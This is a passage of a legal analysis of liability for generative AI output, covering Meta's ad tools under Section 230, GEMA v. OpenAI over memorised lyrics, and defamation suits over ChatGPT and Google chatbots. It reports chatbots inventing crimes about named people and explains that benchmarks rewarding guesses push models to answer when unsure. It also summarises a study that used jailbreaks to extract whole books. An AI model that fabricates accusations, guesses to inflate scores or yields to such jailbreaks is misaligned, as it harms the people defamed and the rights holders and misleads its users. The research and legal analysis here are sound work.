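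After overcoming Section 230, the investors still had to state a claim. Seeborg dismissed their claims for breach of contract and discrimination but let them pursue negligence, unjust enrichment and aiding and abetting fraud. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the fraud, and Meta replied that it had relied heavily on automated systems to review advertisements. Seeborg called the advertisements "facially ridiculous" and said that Meta could not disclaim knowledge on the ground that it had used software for the first check. He also thought Meta might have acquired knowledge earlier, when a scammer asked the tool for an advertisement with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous returns.

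In *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026) objected that this part of the ruling penalised Meta for having automated review instead of no review, and that Meta had no specific knowledge of these advertisements. She added that if the advertisements were so obviously absurd, the investors may find it hard to show that anyone reasonably relied on them. Seeborg's alternative theory has the same gap as his first. It is possible that no employee read the scammer's request, and he did not explain when information inside an automated system becomes the company's knowledge.

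### Spreading someone else's text

The claimants in *Suddeth v. Meta*, the other case decided that day, were licensed financial professionals whose names and photographs scammers had used to promote penny stocks. They argued that Meta helped develop the advertisements by using machine learning to send them to receptive people. Seeborg dismissed the case, with permission to amend. He wrote that the scammers alone had chosen to use the claimants' likenesses and claim their endorsement, and that the allegation of amplification was "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". He cited *Dyroff* and called the targeting tools content-neutral.

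He distinguished *Bouck* because the investors in that case had accused Meta of helping to make the content. This distinction follows from *Dirty World*'s definition of material contribution. But the results depended on what the plaintiffs alleged, and the two groups of scammers may have used much the same software. Another claimant could try to avoid the result in *Suddeth* by alleging that the scammers had also used Meta's generative tool.

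Whether that would help a plaintiff depends on the wrong alleged. The investors in *Bouck* complained of false promises, which software can add to an advertisement. The advisers complained that someone had impersonated them. If a scammer uploads an adviser's photograph and invents the endorsement, an extra sentence from Meta about steady income does not create the impersonation, although it may make it more persuasive. It would be different if Meta's tools generated a picture of the adviser or a quotation attributed to the adviser. Forrest faces this problem too, since he is also suing over the use of his name and face.

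The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026) reported that the advisers instead dropped their claims about the advertisements and conceded that the impersonation had happened only in WhatsApp chats. At a hearing in August, Seeborg called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

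A higher court has supported the protection for spreading content. In April 2026, the Ninth Circuit considered claims that Meta had designed Facebook to encourage anti-Rohingya content, which had allegedly incited violence in Myanmar. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, Judge Ryan Nelson (2026) held for the panel that Section 230 barred the claims. *Bouck*'s conclusion about generated text has no comparable support.

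### How the investors lost

Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* on 11 June 2026, partly because of his March ruling. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 bars many state-law class actions over false statements connected with buying or selling nationally traded securities. Congress wanted such cases to proceed under federal securities law, which sets stricter requirements. Meta argued that if it had helped write the false advertisements, as the investors said, they were suing over Meta's own false statements in connection with their share purchases.

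Seeborg agreed. The investors tried to separate the advertisements, which had drawn them into the chat groups, from their later decision to buy shares. Seeborg replied that if the statements had mattered to the purchase, the Act barred the claims, and if they had not, the claims failed anyway. Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, saw a familiar pattern in which the argument that defeats a Section 230 defense also defeats the claim.

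On 17 July another judge in the district dismissed *Daigneau v. Meta* and *Irving v. Meta* on the same ground. The investors in these cases had bought shares in Ostin Technology and Jayud Global Logistics after seeing advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They too alleged that Meta had helped to create, optimise and target the advertisements. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* put the alleged losses in the two cases at nearly $30 million.

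None of these dismissals rejected the March reasoning about Section 230, and the securities statute would not affect a similar fraud that sold miracle cures or holiday homes. Investors could also try a federal claim, as the law professor Seth Oranburg suggested in Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* (2026). Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, the "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it. Oranburg argued that a platform might be the maker if its AI had that authority over the assembled advertisement, though he acknowledged that no court had ruled on the question. However, the scammer starts the campaign and pays for it, so Meta has a good argument that the scammer kept ultimate authority. Goldman doubted that the *Bouck* investors would bring a federal claim.

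An appeal in *Bouck* is unlikely to settle the Section 230 issue. Meta won the case, so it has no judgment to overturn, and an appeal by the investors would mainly concern securities law. In *Forrest*, Meta cannot immediately appeal a refusal to apply Section 230, because of the rule that Judge Jacqueline Nguyen set out for the Ninth Circuit in *California v. Meta*. The Ninth Circuit may have to wait for a final judgment in *Forrest*, or for a different case, before it considers whether Meta provides the text that its tools write.

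### How much generated text belongs to the developer

Seeborg compared the user's request with the tool's output and attributed the difference to Meta. He did not ask what data Meta had trained the model on, how Meta had tuned it, or whether anyone at the company had foreseen the sentence about a "proven system". This approach makes the claimant's task much easier, because a prompt and an output may be enough to show who added a statement. Training records could still help prove knowledge or carelessness.

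The comparison also suggests that new wording is not always a new statement, a limit that the phrase "the creation of Meta" does not make clear. Goldman offered one reading of the ruling, under which Section 230 does not cover anything new that a model writes but may still cover material that it copies word for word from the user or an index. That reading is simple to apply, but it does not distinguish new wording from new statements. In the Reuters experiment, "steady weekly income" largely repeats the journalist's promise of weekly returns, while "Our proven system" adds a claim that the method has a record of success. If that claim is false, the falsehood did not come from the journalist.

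The material-contribution test gives a reason to treat the two phrases differently, though Seeborg did not. The table shows how far the rulings go and where the answer depends on argument.

| What the software does | Example | Position under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses who sees the advertisement | Sending a scam to receptive users | Protected in *Suddeth*; not protected in *Liapes*, where the choice itself was allegedly discriminatory |
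| Rearranges the advertiser's material | Putting an uploaded photograph beside uploaded text | *Forrest* and *Bouck* let claims proceed; by argument, protected unless the new arrangement creates the unlawful meaning |
| Repeats the advertiser's claim | "10% weekly returns" | By argument, protected, because the advertiser supplied the falsehood |
| Rewords the claim | "Steady weekly income" | Unsettled; *Bouck* read literally denies protection, but the advertiser supplied the main idea |
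| Adds a false claim | "Our proven system" | Not protected under *Bouck*, if the claimant proves that the tool wrote it |

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers writing for the firm Katten, argued that even a generative tool should count as neutral because its output depends on what the user enters and it works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose. Both points are fair, but a tool that treats every advertiser alike can still supply the false statement in an advertisement.

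They also criticised Seeborg for calling Meta a creator when he could have found only material contribution. In their view, a creator may face direct liability, including for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act, which does not require proof of intent. The distinction makes little difference to the defence, because the statute's definition covers both creation and development. It could matter once the defence has failed, although the fraud claim in *Bouck* still required knowledge.

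Neutral tools therefore remain protected for many of their established uses, including search, ranking and ordinary targeting. Some uses of generative AI may also be protected. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, cites *Ryan v. X Corp.*, in which the Northern District of California held in 2024 that a website did not lose protection by using generative AI to moderate posts. A model used only to decide whether a post should stay online adds nothing to the post. The firm advises platforms to separate hosting from generating, label AI text, and document that outputs derive from what users said. Such documentation may help less than the firm hopes, since Seeborg attributed the generated language to Meta even though he accepted that the scammers had inspired it.

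None of these cases involved a chatbot, but the same reasoning would in one respect be harsher on a chatbot's developer, because a user who supplies only Robby Starbuck's name has not asked for an accusation, whereas the scammers had asked for an advertisement that promised impossible returns. Comparing the prompt with the output can also overstate the developer's contribution, because text the model memorised will be missing from the prompt even though an outside author wrote it.

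## Song lyrics in ChatGPT and the choice of training data

On 11 November 2025 a court in Munich decided whether OpenAI or its users were responsible for song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. The prompts contained little more than the song titles. The court compared the output with the training data. If it had compared the output with the prompts, as Seeborg did in *Bouck*, it would have attributed every line to OpenAI, although songwriters had written them.

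*GEMA v. OpenAI* is a case about German copyright law and did not involve Section 230. The statute would not have helped OpenAI against the same claim in the United States either, because it excludes intellectual property law. The case matters here because the court traced particular outputs to decisions about training, which the American judges in the Meta cases did not try to do.

### Nine songs and some simple questions

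GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, sued two OpenAI companies over nine songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". Both sides accepted that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on all nine. According to LG München I's judgment *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song, or for its chorus or first verse. ChatGPT answered without searching the web, so the lyrics had to come from the model.

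The answers mixed memorised text with invented text. ChatGPT gave all 25 words of the chorus of "36 Grad" correctly when the lawyers asked for it, but made up a first verse when they asked for that.

OpenAI argued that the user alone makes the copy, because the prompt largely determines the content and starts an automatic process. It also said that GEMA had provoked the answers by testing prompts repeatedly and setting up custom versions of the chatbot as "experts in song lyrics". To show what a user can extract, OpenAI submitted a riddle of 13 small tasks, such as giving another word for "breathless" and multiplying six by six. Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs.

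The court thought the riddle helped GEMA, because OpenAI had needed 13 carefully steered questions to get a few lines, whereas GEMA had only asked for the lyrics. Under German law, whoever controls the act of copying is the person who makes the copy. The court held that OpenAI had this control because it ran the models, had chosen the lyrics as training data, had trained the models, and was responsible for their architecture and the resulting memorisation. A user who provokes an output might take over control, but one who asks a simple question only triggers the copying.

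OpenAI also compared itself to search engines and platforms, which German courts treat more leniently. The court replied that those services are intermediaries for other people's content, while OpenAI determined what its models contained. It rejected a comparison with online recording services for a similar reason. A person who records a radio programme chooses something a broadcaster is transmitting, and the service supplies only the equipment.

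The word "selected" is the weakest part of this reasoning. OpenAI said that much of its data came from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages that wasn't assembled for its songs. Probably nobody at OpenAI decided to include "Männer" in particular. The court treated including a text as selecting it, which makes sense in copyright law, where a company is expected to check its right to use a work. But including a text is much weaker evidence that the company intended, or even knew of, a particular output.

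The court found that OpenAI knew about memorisation in general. In 2021, researchers extracted more than 600 passages of training text from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI confirmed the matches, and one of the researchers worked at OpenAI. The court therefore held that OpenAI was at least negligent. It ordered the company to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose related revenue and pay damages. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) notes that GEMA lost a separate claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

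### The appeal and the wider dispute

OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*. Besides who makes the output, the appeal court may have to consider the lower court's finding that the model itself contains a copy of the lyrics. German law, like the EU directive behind it, allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to extract information. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the lower court applied this exception to assembling the training data but not to memorisation during training.

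OpenAI maintains that its models learn patterns and do not store training data, according to Music Week's *GEMA welcomes German court ruling on ChatGPT copyright case*. *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, on the legal blog TechnoLlama, also objected to the term "storage". The objection is technically reasonable, since the weights contain no identifiable file that holds a song. But the court said it did not matter whether the process was called storing, copying or learning. It was enough that the model could produce a recognisable version of the lyrics, much as an MP3 file reproduces a song after discarding some of the recorded sound.

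The same court ruled against the music-generation company Suno on 31 July 2026. The order in LG München I (2026) forbids Suno from copying the songs for training in the United States. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reported that the judges applied the American rule of fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. It also reported that they contradicted an English ruling in Getty's case against Stability AI on whether a model holds copies.

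The EU's highest court may not settle the matter soon. In a case about Google's Gemini chatbot, the court's adviser Szpunar (2026) concluded in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that training involves acts of copying, but he advised the judges not to answer the questions about training. According to a press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he did so because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and because the publisher's right covers "online use" of the articles, which does not include training.

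A similar argument succeeded in an American copyright case, *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). A federal appeals court held that customers, not the cable company, made the copies when they pressed "record" on the company's remote video recorder. OpenAI could compare writing a prompt to pressing that button. The comparison works better when a user pastes in a text and asks for it back than when the user gives only a song's title and the model produces the lyrics.

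### How a model memorises a text

A model memorises a passage when training makes each next word so probable that the whole sequence is likely to come out. This takes very high probabilities. For a passage of 50 tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model predicts), the chance of an exact copy is the product of 50 separate probabilities. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, it will reproduce the passage about once in 200 attempts. To do so half the time, it needs an average of about 98.6% per token:

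0.90⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005  0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5

Probabilities rise so high mainly because passages are repeated in the training data. Each time a passage recurs, training adjusts the weights towards the same sequence. A popular song appears on many lyrics sites, and a famous novel appears in pirated copies, study guides and quotations. Larger models also memorise more, because they have more weights to fit individual passages. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in 2023 that memorisation rose steadily with repetition, model size and the length of the passage in the prompt.

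The amount of text that models memorise varies widely between books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) used 200 books to test 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The method takes passages from throughout each book, gives the model the start of each passage and calculates the probability that it will produce the rest word for word. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 50-token passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter novel at least half the time. For an older Meta model of nearly the same size, the figure was 4.4%. Meta had trained the newer model on roughly ten times as much text, which probably included more copies of the book and of passages from it.

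Commercial chatbots usually have safeguards against reproducing books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them by supplying the beginning of a book, asking for the continuation, then repeatedly asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel in long, nearly exact passages, without a jailbreak (a prompt altered to get around a model's refusals). Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 needed one. Claude then produced four whole books almost word for word, including the Harry Potter novel, of which 95.8% was recovered, while GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4% of that novel.

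These four results would differ under the Munich court's distinction between simple and provoking prompts. A user who jailbreaks a model has done far more to obtain the text than GEMA's lawyers did. The requests to Gemini and Grok fall in between, because the researchers supplied the opening words but did not have to overcome a refusal. In all four cases, however, the user could obtain the book only because the developer's training had made the model able to reproduce it.

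### Tracing an output to its sources

The Munich court could rely on a simple comparison because OpenAI admitted training on the lyrics and the matching passages were too long and distinctive to be a coincidence. Most disputes will be harder. OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, automates the comparison for the institute's own models, whose training data is public. Within seconds, it searches trillions of tokens for word-for-word matches with parts of an answer and shows the documents that contain them.

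A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from that document, especially if the same sentence appears in thousands of others. The absence of a match does not prove that the model invented a claim, since it may have paraphrased a source. Outsiders cannot run such a search on ChatGPT because OpenAI does not publish its training data. Statistical tests can suggest memorisation without the data, by measuring the probability a model assigns to each word, but they do not identify the source.

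Influence functions approach the problem differently. They estimate how an output would change if a particular document had counted slightly more in training, without actually training the model again:

I(z) ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z; θ)

Here f is the log-probability of the output, L is the model's prediction error on document z, and θ is the weights. The two gradients, marked ∇, show how small changes to the weights would affect f and L, and H describes how the training error curves around the final weights. A positive result means that counting the document more heavily in training would make the output more likely. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. They found that a document's estimated influence fell to almost nothing when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the output.

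These estimates can find influential documents that share no wording with an answer, which OLMoTrace cannot. But they rest on heavy approximations for models of this size, and an influential document may not contain the claim. For example, a news report about one person's trial might make a false accusation against someone else more likely. The report would be evidence of how the model came to make the accusation, but the reporter would not have provided that accusation.

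The most reliable way to learn what a document contributed is to retrain the model without it. OpenAI told the Munich court that training a new model takes six months, so nobody is likely to do this for one song. Researchers can do it for a whole subject with smaller models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an experiment on removing information that could help someone make a biological weapon. The researchers searched the training data for suspicious terms, then used a second model to judge the documents that contained them. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and compared the results.

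The filtered models had learned much less about the dangerous material and performed as well as the others on unrelated tasks. The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtering withstood this more than ten times as well as safety training applied only after pretraining. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

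This is strong evidence that the choice of training data can change what a model can output, and that the effect can persist after other people train the model further. But the evidence concerns a whole body of knowledge, while a claimant usually complains about one sentence. If a developer removed every page about dentistry from the training data, the model would contain little information about dentists, but it could still falsely state that a particular dentist had been convicted of a crime.

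### Data choices under the American tests

GEMA's victory does not carry over directly to Section 230, because copyright infringement and defamation are unlawful for different reasons. The lyrics themselves were lawful, and the wrong was copying them without permission, which OpenAI's training led to. If a model repeats a libel from a web page, the falsehood was already there. The material-contribution test depends on who supplied what makes the content unlawful, so a data choice that caused an output may still not be a material contribution to it. The American rulings discussed so far did not concern training data, so what follows is argument rather than a summary of case law.

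Of the choices about training data, taking in the open web most resembles running a search engine. Suppose a blogger falsely writes that a dentist lost her licence, and a model repeats the sentence. The blogger supplied the falsehood, and the developer collected the page along with billions of others, so both tests favour the developer. Because Section 230 is a defence, the developer would still have to prove that the sentence came from the blogger. A tool like OLMoTrace would therefore help the developer more than the dentist. The case is harder when the author never put the text online. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), the Ninth Circuit required that a reasonable person in the service's position would think the author had provided the material for publication online. A reasonable person could easily think that of a blog post, but not of a leaked private letter.

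Selecting a source, or repeating it in the training data, involves more judgement. A developer may choose to train on an encyclopedia several times and a gossip site only once. If it repeats the gossip site instead, the site's libels become more likely to appear in answers. But Dirty World's manager kept his protection even though he selected which accusations to publish, and *Suddeth* treated amplification as facilitating someone else's fraud. By analogy, a developer should not lose the defence for repetition alone. The case is different if the developer wants the source for its unlawful content. A company that bought stolen medical records so that its model could answer questions about named patients would be much more like Accusearch.

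A developer that fails to filter out a bad source has usually contributed nothing to it. The *Roommates.com* majority did not want websites to be liable for tacitly accepting what their users wrote. A claimant might argue negligence on the ground that *Deep Ignorance* shows developers can filter effectively, but failing to remove text does not make the developer its author. Section 230(c)(2) also gives some protection to good-faith filtering of objectionable material. A filter that keeps an accusation but removes its correction is a harder case. If the filter discards short pages and the correction happens to be short, the choice has nothing to do with the libel. But when a developer removes reports of acquittals because it wants a model that sounds tough on crime, the effect is much closer to deleting the word "not".

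A developer's claim to neutrality is weakest when it commissions text. If its employees write sample answers, the developer has written them itself. Text from outside contractors formally comes from someone else, and paying for it does not necessarily remove the defence. In *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), a federal trial court protected AOL although it had paid Matt Drudge for the gossip column that contained the alleged libel. Accusearch lost because it had paid for material that was unlawful to disclose. A developer that orders a thousand biographies and receives one libel is closer to AOL's position. It would be closer to Accusearch's if it ordered damaging stories about a named politician.

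A developer can also have a model write training text. *Deep Ignorance* includes instructions for turning scientific documents into lectures and multiple-choice exams. The original scientists supply the facts, but a model that the developer chose and instructed writes the new text. If the rewriting introduces a false statement about someone and the finished model memorises it, the developer can find the statement in its training data but can't attribute it to an outside author.

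### Somebody else's words

A developer has its best argument under Section 230 when its model reproduces existing text, because another person wrote the words. But reproduced text is also the output most exposed to a copyright claim, against which Section 230 is no defence. Suppose a chatbot repeats a newspaper article that libels a politician. If the politician sued, the developer could argue that the newspaper provided the accusation. The newspaper could then use the same match between article and output to show copying.

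In Munich, OpenAI tried to avoid liability for copying by describing ChatGPT's output as independent and original machine generation. That description would be hard to reconcile with a Section 230 defense in an American defamation case, which depends on the content having an outside author. A claimant could quote it to argue that there was none. A court would not normally bind OpenAI to a legal argument that it lost in another country, and a defendant may argue in the alternative. But the factual account of how a model produces a sentence ought to be the same in both cases.

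A developer can reduce its copyright risk by training a model to paraphrase. If the paraphrase preserves the meaning, the original author still supplied any libel in it, and the Section 230 argument still applies, though less strongly. But each change of wording could change the meaning. The reply about "36 Grad" combined a chorus traceable to its songwriters with a verse that had no source. The German court treated the two as a single output and found that the chorus was still recognisable despite the invented verse. Under Section 230, the chorus and verse would have to be considered separately, because responsibility depends on the particular information behind the claim.

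## False accusations by ChatGPT and Bard

Like the invented verse of "36 Grad", the accusation in *Walters v. OpenAI* had no outside author. The case was one of the first American defamation suits about a chatbot. Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued because ChatGPT had described him as an embezzler. OpenAI won in May 2025. Robby Starbuck's suit against Google survived a motion to dismiss in July 2026. Neither court decided whether Section 230 protects a developer whose model makes up a crime, so how the material-contribution test applies to these facts is still open to argument.

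### *Walters v. OpenAI*

On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State. Frederick Riehl, a journalist on the foundation's board, wanted a summary of the complaint. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), he first pasted sections of it into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation, gave only the complaint's web address, and asked for a list of the accusations against the defendant.

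The version Riehl was using could not open web pages, and its first reply said so. When he entered the address again, ChatGPT summarised a nonexistent lawsuit accusing an unnamed treasurer of the foundation of embezzling money. When he asked once more, it named the defendant as Walters, who had never been treasurer. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025) adds that, by Walters's account, ChatGPT then produced the full text of the imaginary complaint, with a wrong case number.

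Riehl had known Walters for years and immediately suspected a mistake. The head of the foundation confirmed the mistake, and Riehl published nothing. The next day he and Walters each entered the exact same prompts, and the accusation did not reappear.

Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the undisputed facts allow only one result. She gave three reasons, each sufficient alone. The first was that the reply was not defamatory, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. He had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT made errors, had received "flat-out fictional responses" before, and was asking about a lawsuit filed after the model's training data ended. The passages of the order that Goldman quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* are about a reader who knew what Riehl knew, although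 Quinn Emanuel summarised the finding as being that no reasonable person could have believed the output. An employer who asked ChatGPT about Walters, with no document to check the answer against, might well have believed it. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, also doubted that disclaimers would remain as effective as people come to trust chatbots more.

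The second reason was lack of fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a system it knew would invent things. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, under which a company is liable for harm even if it was careful. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that because he failed to show negligence, he also could not show actual malice, which is harder to prove.

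OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors counted in its favour. The judge credited its "industry-leading efforts" to align ChatGPT's output with what users intend (quoted in Thyagarajan, 2025, *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*). The evidence came from OpenAI's expert, whom Walters did not try to rebut. Goldman pointed out that a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the industry standard by which courts will judge it, which may be hard on smaller developers.

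The third reason was that Walters could not recover any damages. He had conceded that the reply did him no harm, and he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 in the motion on which it won the case. The brief's table of authorities lists only Georgia statutes. OpenAI argued that the outcome would be the same for "a newspaper, book, or blog", although a newspaper has no Section 230 defence for what its own reporters write.

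### *Starbuck v. Google*

Starbuck is suing over 22 statements that Google's AI products generated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Besides the assault conviction, they include accusations of rape and a claim that he pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Google has not contended that any of them is true. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) described the case as being about Bard, Google's first chatbot built on a large language model. However, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) states that Bard's statements date from 2023 and that Starbuck is not suing over them.

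Starbuck uses them to show that Google had been warned. He complained publicly about Bard in December 2023, and a Google employee wrote to him the same day. Google merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini, in February 2024. In 2025 he sent two letters that reached Google's legal department. The second was dated two days before the first of the 22 statements.

Google asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss the case before discovery, and Judge Meghan Adams refused on 24 July 2026. In Delaware, a claim survives a motion to dismiss if success is possible, even if it is not probable. Google argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication to anyone else, actual malice by Google or, if Tennessee law applied, damage. Adams rejected all three arguments. Starbuck had alleged that two people approached him about false claims from Google's AI, and she accepted his account of emotional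 distress as an allegation of damage.

Some of Starbuck's other allegations came from the chatbot's replies. According to one reply, Google's AI had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Another described a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to disbelieve the chatbot about him but believe it about Google. It also suggested that manipulative prompts had produced the reply about bias. Adams answered that she had to draw inferences in Starbuck's favour. She thought it possible that the product could examine its own design and had reported it correctly. She called the theory sensational but let it stand until discovery.

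These replies are very weak evidence. A language model has no log of its past conversations unless someone gives it one, and its weights contain no record of why employees tuned it as they did. It generates an account of its own training the same way it generates anything else, so the figure of 2,843,917 users may be fictitious, like the shooting. If Google did tune its model against Starbuck, its internal records would contain much better proof, and discovery will show whether they do.

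The letters could matter more, because in *Walters* nobody had told OpenAI about the error before the lawsuit, and Adams treated that as an important difference. But neither side had shown her the letters, so she did not know which false statements they identified. Starbuck will also have to prove that the particular people responsible for the output acted with malice. Adams would not yet rule out that Google's lawyers were among those people.

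She also declined to consider Google's disclaimers, because she had no evidence of which warnings had appeared to which users. Cason had that kind of evidence when she ruled for OpenAI. Even if Google had it too, it could not simply repeat OpenAI's argument that the reader disbelieved the claim, because Delaware law does not require the reader to have believed it.

The opinion does not mention Section 230, and none of the three arguments that Adams attributed to Google depends on it. Google assumed for the purposes of the motion that an AI output can be defamatory. The ruling does not prevent Google from raising the statute later. A developer might prefer to win on ordinary defamation law rather than risk the first decision that Section 230 does not cover chatbots, though this is a guess about motive. No further ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026. In a separate suit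 over Google's AI Overviews, a federal judge in Illinois let part of a defamation claim proceed in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

### Why models invent claims

In one of his two conversations with the model, Riehl pasted in the complaint, so the model could use its text. In the other, he gave only a web address, so everything in the summary had to come from the model's weights. Pretraining had taught the model what a legal complaint looks like, and probably some association between Walters and the foundation, for which he was a spokesman. It could not have taught the model about a lawsuit filed that day.

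In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and three colleagues, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explained why such errors survive even careful training. They begin with pretraining, and compare two tasks. One is generating a correct answer. The other is looking at a proposed answer and judging whether it is correct, on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. A model that generates well could also be used as a judge, by checking how probable it makes each proposed answer. Generating is therefore at least as hard as judging, and the errors are related roughly as follows:

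rate of wrong answers generated ≥ 2 × rate of answers misjudged − small corrections

The corrections are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities match its training data reasonably well.

Some facts are very hard to judge because they follow no pattern. Knowing a million birthdays, for example, does not help anyone work out the next one. Kalai and his colleagues related the error rate on such facts to the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once helps estimate how many are missing from the data, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed plenty of others. When the researchers asked one leading model for Kalai's birthday, and told it to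 answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Models probably make more errors about criminal records than about birthdays. Newspapers report convictions, but hardly anyone writes that a particular person has never been convicted. A model asked about a law-abiding activist's criminal record may have no training text that states the correct answer.

A chatbot that lacks the relevant information could still decline to answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that one of their models had an internal mechanism that made it decline questions by default, but that familiar names suppressed this mechanism. When asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he had not written. It recognised his name but lacked the information to answer correctly. People like Walters and Starbuck, who are well known to some audiences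 but barely covered elsewhere, seem especially exposed to this kind of error.

Kalai and his colleagues blame much of the remaining error on the way developers score their models. Most of the popular tests they examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns it an average of 0.2 points, while abstaining earns it 0. Guessing therefore gives the higher expected score, however unsure the model is.

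Deducting points for errors changes this. With a penalty of k points for a wrong answer, a model with confidence p earns an average of

p − (1 − p)k

At 20% confidence, the expected score from guessing is 0.2 − 0.8k, which is negative when k is greater than 0.25. In general, guessing at confidence p has a positive expected score only when p is greater than k/(1 + k).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score from guessing at 20% confidence | Confidence above which guessing pays |
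|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 | −0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −7.0 | 90% |

The researchers proposed that ordinary tests should state such a penalty in their instructions. In figures that OpenAI published with the paper, its older model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions on a short factual test correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and only 26% incorrectly, because it abstained on the other 52%. Ranking the models by correct answers puts o4-mini first, but with a one-point penalty for each error, it would score −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

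This explains a general tendency to guess, but not why ChatGPT accused Walters in particular or why it alleged embezzlement. A uniform penalty for errors also treats a wrong birthday and a false accusation of rape as equally bad, although the accusation injures someone outside the conversation. A developer could require much higher confidence before its model accuses a named person of a crime. Whether doing so would increase the developer's legal exposure is a separate question.

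### Who supplied the accusation

Under the material-contribution test, the relevant part of a libel is the false and damaging claim. Here that was the accusation of embezzlement, which did not come from other writers, Riehl or the foundation's lawyers. ChatGPT learned English, the layout of a complaint and, presumably, Walters's connection with gun rights from other people's writing. Riehl gave it a web address and asked for the accusations against a defendant. The foundation's lawyers wrote the complaint, which the model never read and which made different accusations against someone else.

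Jess Miers, now a law professor at the University of Akron, argued for protection in a 2023 Techdirt article, *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She reasoned that ChatGPT adds no information of its own, because outside authors wrote the text it learned from, a user writes the prompt, and the software calculates a plausible continuation, whatever the subject. The service also doesn't require or encourage unlawful requests. On this view, ChatGPT is much more like the open comment box in *Roommates.com* than the menus, and OpenAI has trained it to refuse some requests that a search engine would satisfy.

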